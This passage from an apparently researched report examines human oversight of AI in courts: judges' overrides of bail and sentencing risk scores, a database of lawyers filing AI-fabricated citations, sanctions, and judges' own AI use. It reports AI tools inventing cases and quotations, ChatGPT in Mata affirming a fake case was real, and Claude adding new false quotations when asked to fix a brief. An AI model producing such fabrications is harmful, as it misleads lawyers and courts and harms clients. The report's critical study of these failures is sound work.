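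When judges overrode the score, age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient sentences than it implied, and Black defendants received longer sentences than it implied. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that bias against members of another group may explain the racial difference. The study used existing records, so unrecorded differences between cases could also have contributed.

Judges may have made some of the lenient overrides for reasons other than prediction. A judge might spare a man prison so that he can keep his job and support his family, even if she agrees that he is high risk. Researchers would count this as an override, and it might raise reoffending, but the judge would not have misunderstood the score.

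Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the score. Fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have risen slightly. Virginia's legislature wanted roughly this outcome when it introduced the score, so the judges' overrides prevented part of the intended reform. The simulation assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had good reasons to imprison the people they did, reoffending would have risen more than the simulation estimated.

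Stevenson (2018) and Albright (2019) also studied judges who receive risk scores at bail hearings, both in Kentucky. Unlike the Dane County trial, neither study could assign scores at random. Albright cautions that a given score need not lead to a given decision, because judges have discretion. According to Shang's *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (2025), the Data Collaborative for Justice found that judges in New York City did not follow the recommendations of the city's assessment and were not consistent across races.

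Without random assignment, researchers can mistake the effect of some other reform for the effect of a score. In Dane County, for example, a new rule began requiring a hearing within 48 hours for most arrested people ten months before the county introduced the PSA. A simple comparison of bail decisions before and after the PSA could have mixed up the effects of the two changes.

This problem also affects the wider literature, where the results are more favourable to scores than the trial's. A 2019 meta-analysis by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 observational studies and found that risk assessment was associated with less incarceration, with an odds ratio of 0.63. If 40% of people would be incarcerated without risk assessment, that ratio implies that about 30% would be with it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the reductions small, although ten percentage points would be a large change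 for a court. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the strength of the evidence as low.

### When overrides help

An override rate is easy to calculate, which makes it a tempting measure of oversight. In an invented example, two judges each receive 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and each judge overrides 30.

| | First judge | Second judge |
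|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 6 | 18 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 24 | 12 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 14 | 2 |
| Wrong decisions in the end | 38 | 14 |
| Catch rate | 30% | 90% |

The first judge increases the number of errors from 20 to 38, because she accepts 14 wrong recommendations and replaces 24 correct ones with wrong decisions. The second judge reduces it from 20 to 14. Both judges override 30% of the recommendations, so the override rate doesn't measure the quality of their oversight.

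With yes-or-no recommendations, the number of wrong decisions is

wrong decisions = wrong recommendations + overrides − 2 × wrong recommendations overridden

A judge's overrides correct as many errors as they introduce when half of them hit wrong recommendations, here 15 out of 30. The first judge does no better than if she had picked 30 recommendations to override at random, which would include six wrong ones on average. Although she overrides often, she also relies too much on the recommendations, since she accepts 70% of the wrong ones. Sentencing is more complicated than a yes-or-no decision because a judge can be right to depart from a recommendation but depart too far.

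In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang used the random assignment of bail cases to compare how well 62 judges' overrides of an algorithm worked. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, some of the judges did better than the algorithm.

To find out why, the researchers collected facts that judges might have used, such as aggravating circumstances, homelessness, an out-of-state address and a pretrial officer's recommendation. Adding these facts to a statistical model improved its predictions of the successful judges' decisions but worsened its predictions of the unsuccessful judges' decisions. The successful judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The unsuccessful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although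 having one did not predict misconduct particularly well.

Both kinds of judge had information that the algorithm lacked, so extra information alone did not make their overrides useful. The successful judges seem to have been better at picking out the facts that mattered. The evidence is only suggestive because the sample is small, and it doesn't show whether training could teach the others this skill.

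The bail study by Kleinberg and his co-authors suggests where unsuccessful judges may be going wrong. Judges in the study released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48%. They tended to release high-risk people facing minor charges and to treat low-risk people facing serious charges as dangerous. A statistical model trained to imitate the judges' decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges did, perhaps because it captured their usual reasoning without the noise that affected them from case to case.

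In the simulations, the researchers' own algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% or incarceration by up to 41.9%. In Dane County, by contrast, following the tool would have been worse than leaving decisions to the judge. Kleinberg and his co-authors tested a flexible machine-learning model, while Dane County used the PSA, which adds up a few points, and a county framework that turns the total into a recommendation. Whether a judge's overrides help depends on the quality of the advice as well as on the judge.

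### Whether judges rely too much on scores

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance by judges, and that this should ease fears of automation bias in courts. The field studies give good reasons for this conclusion. In Dane County, the judge overrode about a quarter of the recommendations and changed few decisions because of the printout. In Virginia, judges were influenced less by the score over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them follow it more. None of the studies found judges simply copying a score.

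These findings rule out wholesale deference in the courts studied, but they don't show that judges catch wrong recommendations, which a claim about over-reliance has to establish. The first judge in the invented example overrides more often than the Dane County judge did but still accepts most of the errors. The lay participants in Green and Chen's experiment also overrode the score often, and they would have done better by copying it.

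The final Dane County results may show mild over-reliance on the scores. The printout reduced the use of signature bonds by 13 percentage points among people with a new-crime score of 5. If the scores distinguished people by risk as poorly as Danser and colleagues suspect, the commissioners gave them too much weight. This can't be settled from the published summary, because nobody knows which of the changed decisions were wrong.

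A judge who ignores a risk score may still be relying on someone else. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. Low reliance on a tool is therefore weak evidence of independent judgment. A fair test would compare how often judges follow misleading risk scores with how often they follow bad advice from prosecutors.

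There is even less reason to apply the conclusion to generative AI. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left document generation out of their review and acknowledge that high-quality studies cover only a few risk scores, mostly in American courts. Several features that help a judge resist a score are missing when a lawyer receives a finished draft.

A judge can ignore a risk score with almost no extra work. She has to hold the hearing, read the police account and make a decision anyway, so the score adds to her reading and replaces little of her work. A lawyer who rejects an AI draft, however, has to write the brief herself. This difference could also affect whether judges and lawyers keep using the tools. A judge who finds the scores unhelpful can stop looking at them, as some judges in Virginia may have done, while a lawyer who stops using a drafting tool loses hours each week.

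The two tasks also call for different kinds of disagreement. A judge can depart from a score without finding any error in it, because she gives liberty more weight than the county's framework does. Many of the overrides in Dane County and Virginia may have happened for this reason. A difference in values doesn't help a lawyer whose draft cites a case that doesn't exist, because she has to suspect the citation and look it up.

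A bail hearing also involves other people before the decision takes effect. In Dane County, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer had access to the same printout as the commissioner and could argue about it at the hearing. When a lawyer uses AI for a brief, the opposing lawyer normally sees the brief only after it is filed, when any fabricated citation is already before the court.

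## Court records of lawyers who filed AI errors

When somebody notices a fabricated citation in a brief, the judge may write a decision about it. These decisions are the best public record of how lawyers came to file AI errors they should have caught. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist who teaches in Paris, began to collect them in April 2025, when he realised how little data existed on the problem. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had found 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026.

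### What Charlotin's database counts

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on material invented by generative AI. To be included, a decision must discuss the use of AI in more than a passing remark. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, although Charlotin includes some decisions in which the court considered an allegation without confirming it. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. An entry may record only a warning or an order to explain, so the total is not a count of sanctions.

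The list had 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had grown to 1,522 by the end of May 2026 and to 2,184 by 10 October.

Most of the cases are American. In June 2026, the list had about 1,600 cases from 35 countries, including 1,116 from the United States, 173 from Canada, 74 from Australia and 59 from Britain, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Charlotin says his American coverage is particularly strong because court information is more accessible in the United States, so the split partly reflects differences in access.

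Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October 2026. Self-represented litigants accounted for 885 (59%), and 587 (39%) involved a lawyer. Entries involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

In the United Kingdom, the share of lawyers looks smaller. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list, which includes suspected and disputed cases. When it reached 100 entries, Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, attributed 64% to self-represented parties and 18% to lawyers or their firms, with the rest mixed or unclear. Nearly half of his entries come from the Employment Tribunal and the First-tier Tribunal, where many people appear without a lawyer, which may explain much of the difference. Lee warns that his figures do not show which group makes errors more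 often.

Among American lawyers, those in small practices appear most often. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* uses Charlotin's data to study 114 cases up to October 2025, involving 129 law firms and government offices. Half of these were solo practices, and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Small practices make up much of the American profession, so they would dominate the list even if they were no more careless than large firms. Their lawyers also have fewer colleagues who might catch an error before filing. Among large firms, Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York firm, apologised for AI errors in April 2026, and the Law Gazette reports that the international firm Pinsent Masons has had AI errors in a court case.

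The list includes specialised legal products as well as general chatbots. Courts named a tool in only 117 of the 587 American lawyer entries that Vaquill counted. Of those 117, about 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel or Lexis. A ban on ChatGPT would therefore have prevented only some of the known cases.

Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors. Of these, 53% were fabricated citations, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases, and 20% were false quotations. A simple search exposes fabricated citations and false quotations, which made up nearly three-quarters of the errors, so probably nobody checked them against the sources before filing.

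That share is probably lower among all the AI errors that lawyers file, because invented cases are the easiest errors for an opponent or a judge to find. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. Omissions hardly appear in the database. A judge who notices that a brief has left out the leading case has little reason to suspect AI, since lawyers have always missed cases.

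### Errors that never reach the database

An AI error reaches Charlotin's list only if the lawyer's own side misses it, someone else notices it, and a court writes about it:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share whose drafts contain an error × share of those errors that reviewers miss × share that someone notices later × share that a court discusses

Researchers can count the court decisions about fabricated citations, but they don't know how many drafts contained one or what share of the filed errors went unnoticed. They therefore can't work out the catch rate, which is the share of these drafts that lawyers catch before filing. Suppose, with invented figures, that lawyers in one city produce 1,000 drafts with a fabricated citation and catch 900. Opponents and judges notice half of the remaining 100, and courts write 50 decisions. In another city, lawyers produce only 100 such drafts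 and catch none. Opponents and judges again notice half, so the database would show 50 decisions for each city, although the catch rate is 90% in the first and zero in the second.

*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the software company Clio, divides more than 955 known American cases by the roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023, which gives a rate of about one in 41,000. Clio acknowledges that this leaves out errors nobody noticed. The 40 million also include lawsuits in which nobody used AI, and many in which nobody wrote a legal argument, such as uncontested debt claims. The risk for a lawyer who files an AI-assisted brief could therefore be far higher.

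Charlotin does not consider the number of cases large, "all things considered". He may be right about the cases courts have recorded, but the database can't show whether unrecorded errors are rare. The Bloomberg Law opinion article *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* urges Congress to require the federal courts' administrative office to report all AI-related sanctions. This would make the count of sanctions more complete, but it wouldn't reveal errors that nobody noticed.

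The number of cases may have started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. He told Robert that better AI models and tools were largely responsible. However, Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* found that citation errors did not fall steadily across ChatGPT models up to GPT-5.1, though newer models may have improved.

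Part of the fall may also be due to cases being added to the database late. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, they add up to 1,390 cases for 2026, which leaves 944 from earlier years. The database had only 712 cases in late December 2025, so about a quarter of the older cases must have been added after the year ended. Similar late additions could erase much of the 19% drop between the first and third quarters of 2026. Courts also take time to respond, so a fall in decisions may reflect what lawyers filed many months earlier.

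### When lawyers let AI check AI

*Mata v. Avianca*, decided in 2023, made the problem famous. Roberto Mata sued the airline, saying a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. One of his lawyers used ChatGPT to research a response to Avianca's motion to dismiss because the firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases. ChatGPT made up at least six decisions and quotations from them. A colleague signed the response without reading the cases.

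Avianca's lawyers and the court then questioned the citations. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered that it was. According to Charlotin's summary of the decision, the lawyers stood by the cases and filed supposed copies of them, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith. He ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000, and to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

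A lawyer who checks a brief with a second chatbot, or with the same one again, can still miss false citations. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, Affable's lawyer filed a brief in June 2025 that cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. He told the court that he had found cases through an internet search and then put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He never checked the citations himself, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026).

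Those three rounds seem to have given little protection. If each had independently caught half of the false citations, one in eight would have remained. For 14 to remain at that rate, the draft would have needed 112 false citations, but the brief cited only 60 cases. The rounds may have repeated one another's mistakes, or an AI tool that was supposed to improve the text may have added false citations.

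Judge Katherine Polk Failla found the problem and ordered the lawyer to explain. His response also appeared to be AI-generated and contained another false citation. While that matter was pending, he filed a proposed reply brief that cited another nonexistent case. Law360's *Atty Apologizes For Citation Error In IP Dispute* (2025) says that in August 2025 a lawyer for Affable's co-defendant reported a false citation in a recent filing, which Affable's lawyer called a "clerical error".

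In February 2026 the judge, in the federal court for the Southern District of New York, struck out Affable's filings and entered a default judgment, so the lawyer's client lost without a decision on the merits. The judge wrote that the court did not oppose using AI for research and writing, but was acting because the lawyer refused to verify his filings. In October the court ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the attorney who had reported the errors.

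In *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, a personal injury case in Louisiana, the plaintiff's lawyer had Claude write a brief, and a law clerk found fabricated quotations in the draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. Judge Jerry Edwards then found seven quotations in it that did not appear in the decisions cited or misrepresented them. In May 2026 he fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) quotes the judge, who found it hard to fathom how the lawyer could have "blindly and solely trusted Claude" to repair the brief.

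The clerk's review worked, but it covered only the first draft. When an AI tool corrects a document, it writes new text that can contain new errors, even in passages that were right before. The lawyer already had evidence that Claude had invented quotations in this brief, so the second version needed at least as much checking as the first.

### Several lawyers and nobody reading the cases

A second lawyer on a case adds little protection against AI errors if neither lawyer checks the cited decisions. In December 2025, an Illinois court ordered a law firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 over AI errors. Several partners had been involved, but none had checked the cited decisions.

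A law firm from another state often needs local counsel, a lawyer admitted to the local court, to sign its papers, and that lawyer may have had no part in the research. In June 2026 Judge Sharion Aycock sanctioned lawyers on both sides of a Mississippi case whose AI-assisted briefs cited nonexistent cases. The Straits Times reports that she fined four lawyers a total of $8,000, barred two of them from the district's courts for two years, and warned against "serving as a rubberstamp when acting as local counsel".

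The state and month suggest that the case, which the report does not name, was *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer ignored the firm's written policy on verification. When both sides file AI text that they haven't checked, they also lose the safeguard of having an opponent check their citations, because a lawyer who doesn't look up her own citations is unlikely to look up the other side's.

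Supervisors can also face sanctions, as one did in *Hill v. Workday* (2026). They often have the authority to delay a filing or insist on a check, but they would have less reason to do so if courts penalized only the lawyer who used the tool.

In another Louisiana case, four lawyers faced possible sanctions for one brief. One of them took sole responsibility and told the court that he was new to AI tools and did not know ChatGPT could invent citations, according to Law360's *Louisiana Atty Takes Responsibility For AI Usage Snafu* (2026). He said this in February 2026, more than two and a half years after the *Mata* decision, so if his account is accurate, he had missed all the publicity.

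Other lawyers know the risk but run short of time. In May 2026 three lawyers for a former Homeland Security official apologised for invented quotations in a motion. The partner who drafted it with Claude blamed "tight time constraints", according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026). Each quotation would have been quick to check, but he may have spent the time on other parts of the case.

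These cases resemble Skitka's flight-simulator experiment, in which pairs of students caught no more of the automated aid's failures than students working alone. But court decisions rarely establish whether each lawyer wrongly believed that another had read the cited cases, or knew that nobody had and filed anyway.

### Automation bias or ordinary neglect

Long before generative AI existed, lawyers signed briefs they hadn't read. Filing an AI tool's error counts as automation bias only if the lawyer also discounts information that contradicts the tool. It helps to ask whether the lawyer would have filed the same text unread if a junior colleague had written it.

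The plaintiff's lawyer in the *LiveVideo* litigation in New York let other people use his court login to file papers that he had not written, reviewed or authorised. One brief still contained an AI tool's offer of "a revised and more coherent version of the text". According to Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026), the magistrate judge treated the AI text as evidence that the lawyer had abandoned his duties, but based the recommended sanctions on other misconduct. The lawyer would almost certainly have failed to review the papers even if they had been written without AI.

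The table sorts the better-documented failures by what the lawyer knew and did.

| Case | Warning before filing | What the lawyer did | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata*, the supposed copies | Opponent and court questioned the cases | Filed copies written by ChatGPT | Automation bias, then bad faith |
| *Brooks* | A clerk found fabricated quotations | Had Claude fix them and did not reread | Automation bias |
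| *Flycatcher*, later filings | The judge had found false citations | Filed more unchecked text | Refusal to check |
| Louisiana, February 2026 | None that he acknowledged | Trusted ChatGPT's citations | Ignorance of the tool |
| Mississippi local counsel | None reported | Acted as a rubber stamp | Neglect that predates AI |
| *LiveVideo* | None reported | Let others file under his login | Neglect that predates AI |

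*Brooks* is the clearest example of automation bias because the lawyer had a clerk review the draft, received specific evidence that Claude was unreliable, and still trusted it to correct itself. In *Mata*, the lawyer also trusted the chatbot to confirm that its own cases existed, although a legal database could have settled the question. *Mata* is a less clear example because the judge found bad faith. By the time the lawyers filed the copies, they may have been avoiding the truth rather than misjudging the tool.

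Charlotin leans towards blaming neglect for many cases. He told Burton, in *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, that many involve sloppy lawyers whose carelessness would once have gone unnoticed. Pfefferkorn similarly points to heavy caseloads, unreliable colleagues and personal problems, all of which caused mistakes before AI.

This explanation fits the large share of fabricated citations. A careless lawyer in 2015 might have copied a citation from an old brief without reading the case, but the case usually existed, so nobody would have known. If the same lawyer now copies a citation from a chatbot, the case may not exist, and anyone who looks it up can tell that he never read it. The number of decisions could therefore rise sharply even if lawyers were no more careless than before.

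But AI may also make lawyers check less, because its fluent drafts contain few of the signs that would make them doubt a trainee's work. Court decisions can't show how often this happens, because they don't record how carefully the same lawyer checked drafts written by people.

Lawyers' own explanations don't establish why they filed the errors either, because lawyers facing punishment have reason to blame ignorance of the technology or a tight deadline rather than admit indifference. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) quotes the judge in *Flycatcher* as concluding that only a few of the lawyer's many answers were true. In *People v. Crabill* (2023), a Colorado lawyer discovered his false citations before a hearing, kept quiet and then falsely blamed a legal intern. The disciplinary judge suspended him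 for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days.

On the available evidence, lawyers in most of the recorded failures seem to have skipped review rather than reviewed carefully and missed the errors. Automation bias is a good explanation for the smaller group who had a specific reason to doubt the tool and relied on it anyway. It may also explain why some of the others never checked the output, but only a comparison with human-written drafts could show that.

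### Whether sanctions deter lawyers

Vaquill found a recorded payment by lawyers in 158 of the database's 587 American entries involving lawyers, or 27%. The median was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204.38, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* in Oregon. These amounts include opponents' legal fees as well as fines. Professional sanctions appear in 116 entries, some of which also list a dollar amount.

Suppose a fabricated citation has a one in ten chance (an invented figure) of leading to a recorded decision. A lawyer who files one would then have about a 2.7% chance of paying a penalty, typically around $3,000. If she considers only that penalty, an hour of checking may not seem worthwhile. But a public decision can also damage her reputation, and a suspension can cost her far more than a fine.

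Fines do not seem to have become more likely as the problem has grown. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, gives figures for all American entries, including those of self-represented litigants. Courts imposed monetary sanctions in 19% of cases in 2025 (97 of 524) and 9% of cases in 2026 up to late July (58 of 668). Some of the 2026 cases were probably still awaiting a decision on sanctions, so the true fall may be smaller.

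The growth in cases after *Mata* is weak evidence that sanctions don't work, because the number of lawyers who use generative AI has also risen steeply. Each AI-assisted brief could have become less likely to contain an error while the total number of errors increased. The apparent fall in 2026 is equally weak evidence that sanctions do work, since better tools or delays in recording cases could explain it.

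The records of individual courts are little more conclusive. Bloomberg Law's *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000, Take CLE for AI Missteps* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Judge Aycock sanctioned a Mississippi lawyer more than $20,000 over fabricated citations and quotations. Six months later she sanctioned four more lawyers. Her earlier decision evidently did not deter them, but it may have led other lawyers to check their work, which no record would show.

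Some lawyers repeat the error after a direct warning. In a New York foreclosure appeal, the defendant's lawyer cited six cases that didn't exist, and the opposing lawyer caught the error. In the reply brief, the defendant's lawyer admitted "a serious error" but cited more fictitious cases. *Beyond the Mirage*, from the New York State Bar Association, reports 23 fake citations in total. The *LiveVideo* plaintiff filed another series of motions, nearly all with signs of AI fabrication, after receiving a financial penalty and an order restricting further motions.

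Repeat offenders may be unusual. Pfefferkorn found that five of the 114 lawyers she studied had more than one case, including a family-court attorney with four in 30 days. Sanctions may have stopped the others from doing it again, but many had little time to reoffend before her study ended, and later errors could have escaped notice.

Sanctions may have a stronger effect on what lawyers do once someone has found the error. In *After the Hallucination*, the legal analyst Adam Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 recent American cases involving lawyers. Serious consequences were much less common when lawyers promptly admitted the problem, and more common when they misled the court, blamed others or made further errors. Lawyers who admit errors quickly may also tend to make smaller ones, so candour may not explain the whole difference. When the original error was highly material, nearly every lawyer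 faced a serious consequence.

In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 because she had failed to verify an AI-drafted reply brief and had then been less than forthcoming about it. The court wrote that she would probably have received a lighter sanction if she had accepted responsibility. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, another federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months, and also suggested that an open admission might have reduced the penalty.

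A genuine correction has to address the argument as well as the fake citations. In *Couvrette*, the lawyers removed the fake cases from a brief but left in the statements of law those cases were supposed to support. The court called this a coverup. A judge reading the edited version would have had fewer false citations to find, but the argument would have had no more support than before.

Reducing sanctions for lawyers who admit their errors encourages them to correct the record, which helps the court and the opponent. It also weakens the incentive to check beforehand, because a lawyer who expects leniency after an apology has less to lose from filing an error. Courts could offset this by still requiring lawyers who apologise to pay for the time other people spent on the false citations.

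Clients sometimes bear the heaviest consequences of a lawyer's failure to check. Affable Avenue lost its case because of its lawyer's filings, and Eugene Volokh, the law professor who reported the decision, suggested that its remaining remedy was presumably a malpractice suit against the lawyer. If clients brought such suits regularly, lawyers would have more to lose than the typical $3,000 penalty. A client relies on its lawyer to read the law and usually can't tell beforehand whether the lawyer has done so.

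## Judges' own use of AI: surveys and withdrawn rulings

The judges who sanction lawyers for AI errors often use AI themselves. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the American federal judges who answered its survey had used at least one AI tool in their work. AI errors have also appeared in judges' rulings. In 2025 two federal judges withdrew decisions that their staff had prepared with AI, and a Georgia appeals court threw out an order that relied on two cases that didn't exist.

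### A random sample of federal judges

Jaitley and colleagues listed 1,738 serving bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges and selected 502 at random, taking about 29% of each group. In December 2025 they emailed the selected judges a five-minute questionnaire, and 112 responded (22.3%). Linna said in Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) that, to the team's knowledge, no earlier study of federal judges' AI use had drawn a random sample.

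Random selection stops researchers from favouring judges who like AI, but judges still choose whether to reply. Of the 112 who did, 69 (62%) had used at least one of the listed tools. If none of the 390 others had used one, the share among all 502 would be 14%, and if all of them had, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the researchers' margin of error of about nine percentage points accounts only for chance in the sampling, not for judges' choice to reply. Bankruptcy judges replied most often and only six appeals judges replied, but weighting each group by its true size raises the share of users only to 63%.

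Only 22% of these judges use an AI tool daily or weekly. Legal research is the most common purpose, reported by 30%, followed by reviewing documents at 15.5%. Two of the 110 judges who answered the question said they use AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, and two said they use it to make decisions.

The judges' answers probably understate their use of AI. Although 38% had never used any of the listed tools, 51% chose "I don't use AI in my work". Fifteen judges reported using a listed tool, three of them weekly, and then said they didn't use AI. Some may not think of a feature inside Westlaw as AI. The 30% figure for research is probably also too low, because 38% of the judges had used Westlaw's AI research tools.

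Of the judges who answered the question, 40% reported that the law clerks, interns or assistants in their chambers use AI for research. Several judges wrote that they didn't know whether or how their staff used it. This is a serious gap because clerks often write the first draft of a ruling.

A third of the judges permit AI use in chambers, 20% formally prohibit it, 18% discourage it without a formal ban, and 24% have no official policy. These labels are a poor guide to what staff may do. One judge who formally prohibits AI lets clerks use Westlaw's AI for research, while another who encourages AI does not let staff use it to write any part of an order or opinion. Several judges who permit AI require staff to verify the output independently, and one treats citing an invented case as grounds for dismissal.

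Fewer judges have had AI training than use AI. In the survey, 39% of the judges recalled court administration offering them AI training. Most of those attended, so about 29% of all the judges had received such training. Among district judges, the figure was 17%.

The judges' comments describe how errors might get past them. One judge, who has between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at a time, is unlikely to notice invented cases in a brief unless the opposing lawyer points them out. Another already worries about missing some nuance when editing a clerk's work and expects AI to multiply that risk. A third described a clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases it cited were fake. A judge who receives only the finished text has not done the research that this clerk had just done.

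The survey covers only federal judges, while most American judges work in state courts, where budgets, tools and rules vary.

### Three drafts that became rulings

Several people normally work on a ruling. A clerk or intern researches the law and writes a draft, somebody checks the citations, and the judge revises and signs it. Staff then enter it on the docket, the court's official record of the case.

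On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey issued an opinion refusing to dismiss *In re CorMedix*, a securities lawsuit. Senator Charles Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, later wrote to Neals that the opinion attributed two quotations to the defendants that nobody had alleged they made, and attributed other quotations to court decisions that didn't contain them (Grassley, 2025). The ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* reports that the opinion also described three cited cases as denying a motion to dismiss when the court had granted it, which made each case appear to support Neals's ruling.

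Neals (2025) explained in a letter to the federal courts' Administrative Office that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission or disclosure. His chambers and the law school both prohibited this. Every draft was supposed to go through several reviews and a citation check, but he wrote that an early version had reached the docket by mistake before these took place. The defendants' lawyer reported the errors on 22 July, and Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. In August he issued a new one with the same result. The errors could still have affected the outcome, because a judge who has already ruled one way may find it hard to consider the question afresh.

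In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order on 20 July 2025 that blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. According to Grassley's (2025) letter to Wingate, the order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties, misquoted the statute, and referred to declarations by four people who appear nowhere in the case. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile public information from the docket as a basis for the draft, and that here too an early draft had reached the docket without final review. The Magnolia Tribune reported that both sides noticed the errors, and that the state's lawyers consulted the plaintiffs before asking for a correction. Wingate replaced the order on 23 July.

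The two judges' explanations aren't fully independent. In their letters, both judges call the text "a draft that should have never been docketed" and describe the usual review in nearly identical sentences, so they may have worked from shared wording. The Washington Times (2025) reports that both judges signed their rulings, but neither judge's letter explains how he came to sign an unreviewed draft or whether he had read it.

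In Georgia, the errors apparently came from a lawyer rather than the judge's staff. A woman asked a trial court to set aside her divorce because her husband had served her by published notice without properly trying to find her. The court refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), the appeals court observed that the husband's lawyer appeared to have prepared the order. She had already cited the same two cases in a filing. Trial judges often sign orders drafted by lawyers, so the false citations could pass from the filing to the order without anyone checking them. The appeals court suspected that the lawyer had used AI, but made no finding on who or what had put the cases into the order.

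| Ruling | Where the errors apparently entered | Check that was missing | Who raised them with the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CorMedix*, New Jersey | An intern's research with ChatGPT | Citation check and review in chambers | The losing side's lawyer, after 22 days |
| Restraining order, Mississippi | A clerk's draft, prepared with Perplexity | Final review in chambers | The state's lawyers, after two days |
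| *Shahid*, Georgia | A lawyer's filing, possibly written with AI | The trial court's check of a lawyer's draft | The losing party, on appeal |

The judges said that nobody carried out the usual review of the two federal drafts, so these cases don't show whether reviewers would have caught the errors. They resemble the many cases in which lawyers filed AI text without reading it. Judges often override risk scores, but having a judge in charge is evidently not enough to keep unchecked text out of rulings.

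Each federal judge tightened his procedures. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently, and staff must print all cited cases from Westlaw and attach them. The printed cases make it easier to check quotations, but they wouldn't reveal that an order names the wrong parties or cites declarations that don't exist. The second clerk has to compare the draft with the case file to find those errors.

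Neals replaced his spoken ban on generative AI with a written one. This removes any doubt about the rule, but the intern had already broken two prohibitions, so a written ban may not be enough. In Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*, David Kemp, who teaches generative AI at Rutgers Law School, calls bans on interns' use a knee-jerk reaction and recommends teaching them when and how to use it. Permission might make interns more willing to disclose using AI, so a reviewer would know to look for invented quotations.

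Perplexity also put the burden of checking on the user. A spokesperson told FedScoop (*Use of Perplexity, ChatGPT behind error-ridden orders, federal judges say*) that the company strongly advises people to check the work of AI assistants, and that its tool had been "1.84% inaccurate" that day. The spokesperson didn't say what the percentage measured, and even a low error rate per statement can leave an error in many long documents.

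### Who can catch an error after the judge signs

When a lawyer files a false citation, the opposing lawyer and the judge each have a chance to find it before the court rules. An error in a ruling has already got past the judge, and the ruling can take effect immediately. Wingate's order blocked a state law before either side had pointed out its mistakes. Once a ruling is issued, the main safeguards are the parties and, if one of them appeals, a higher court.

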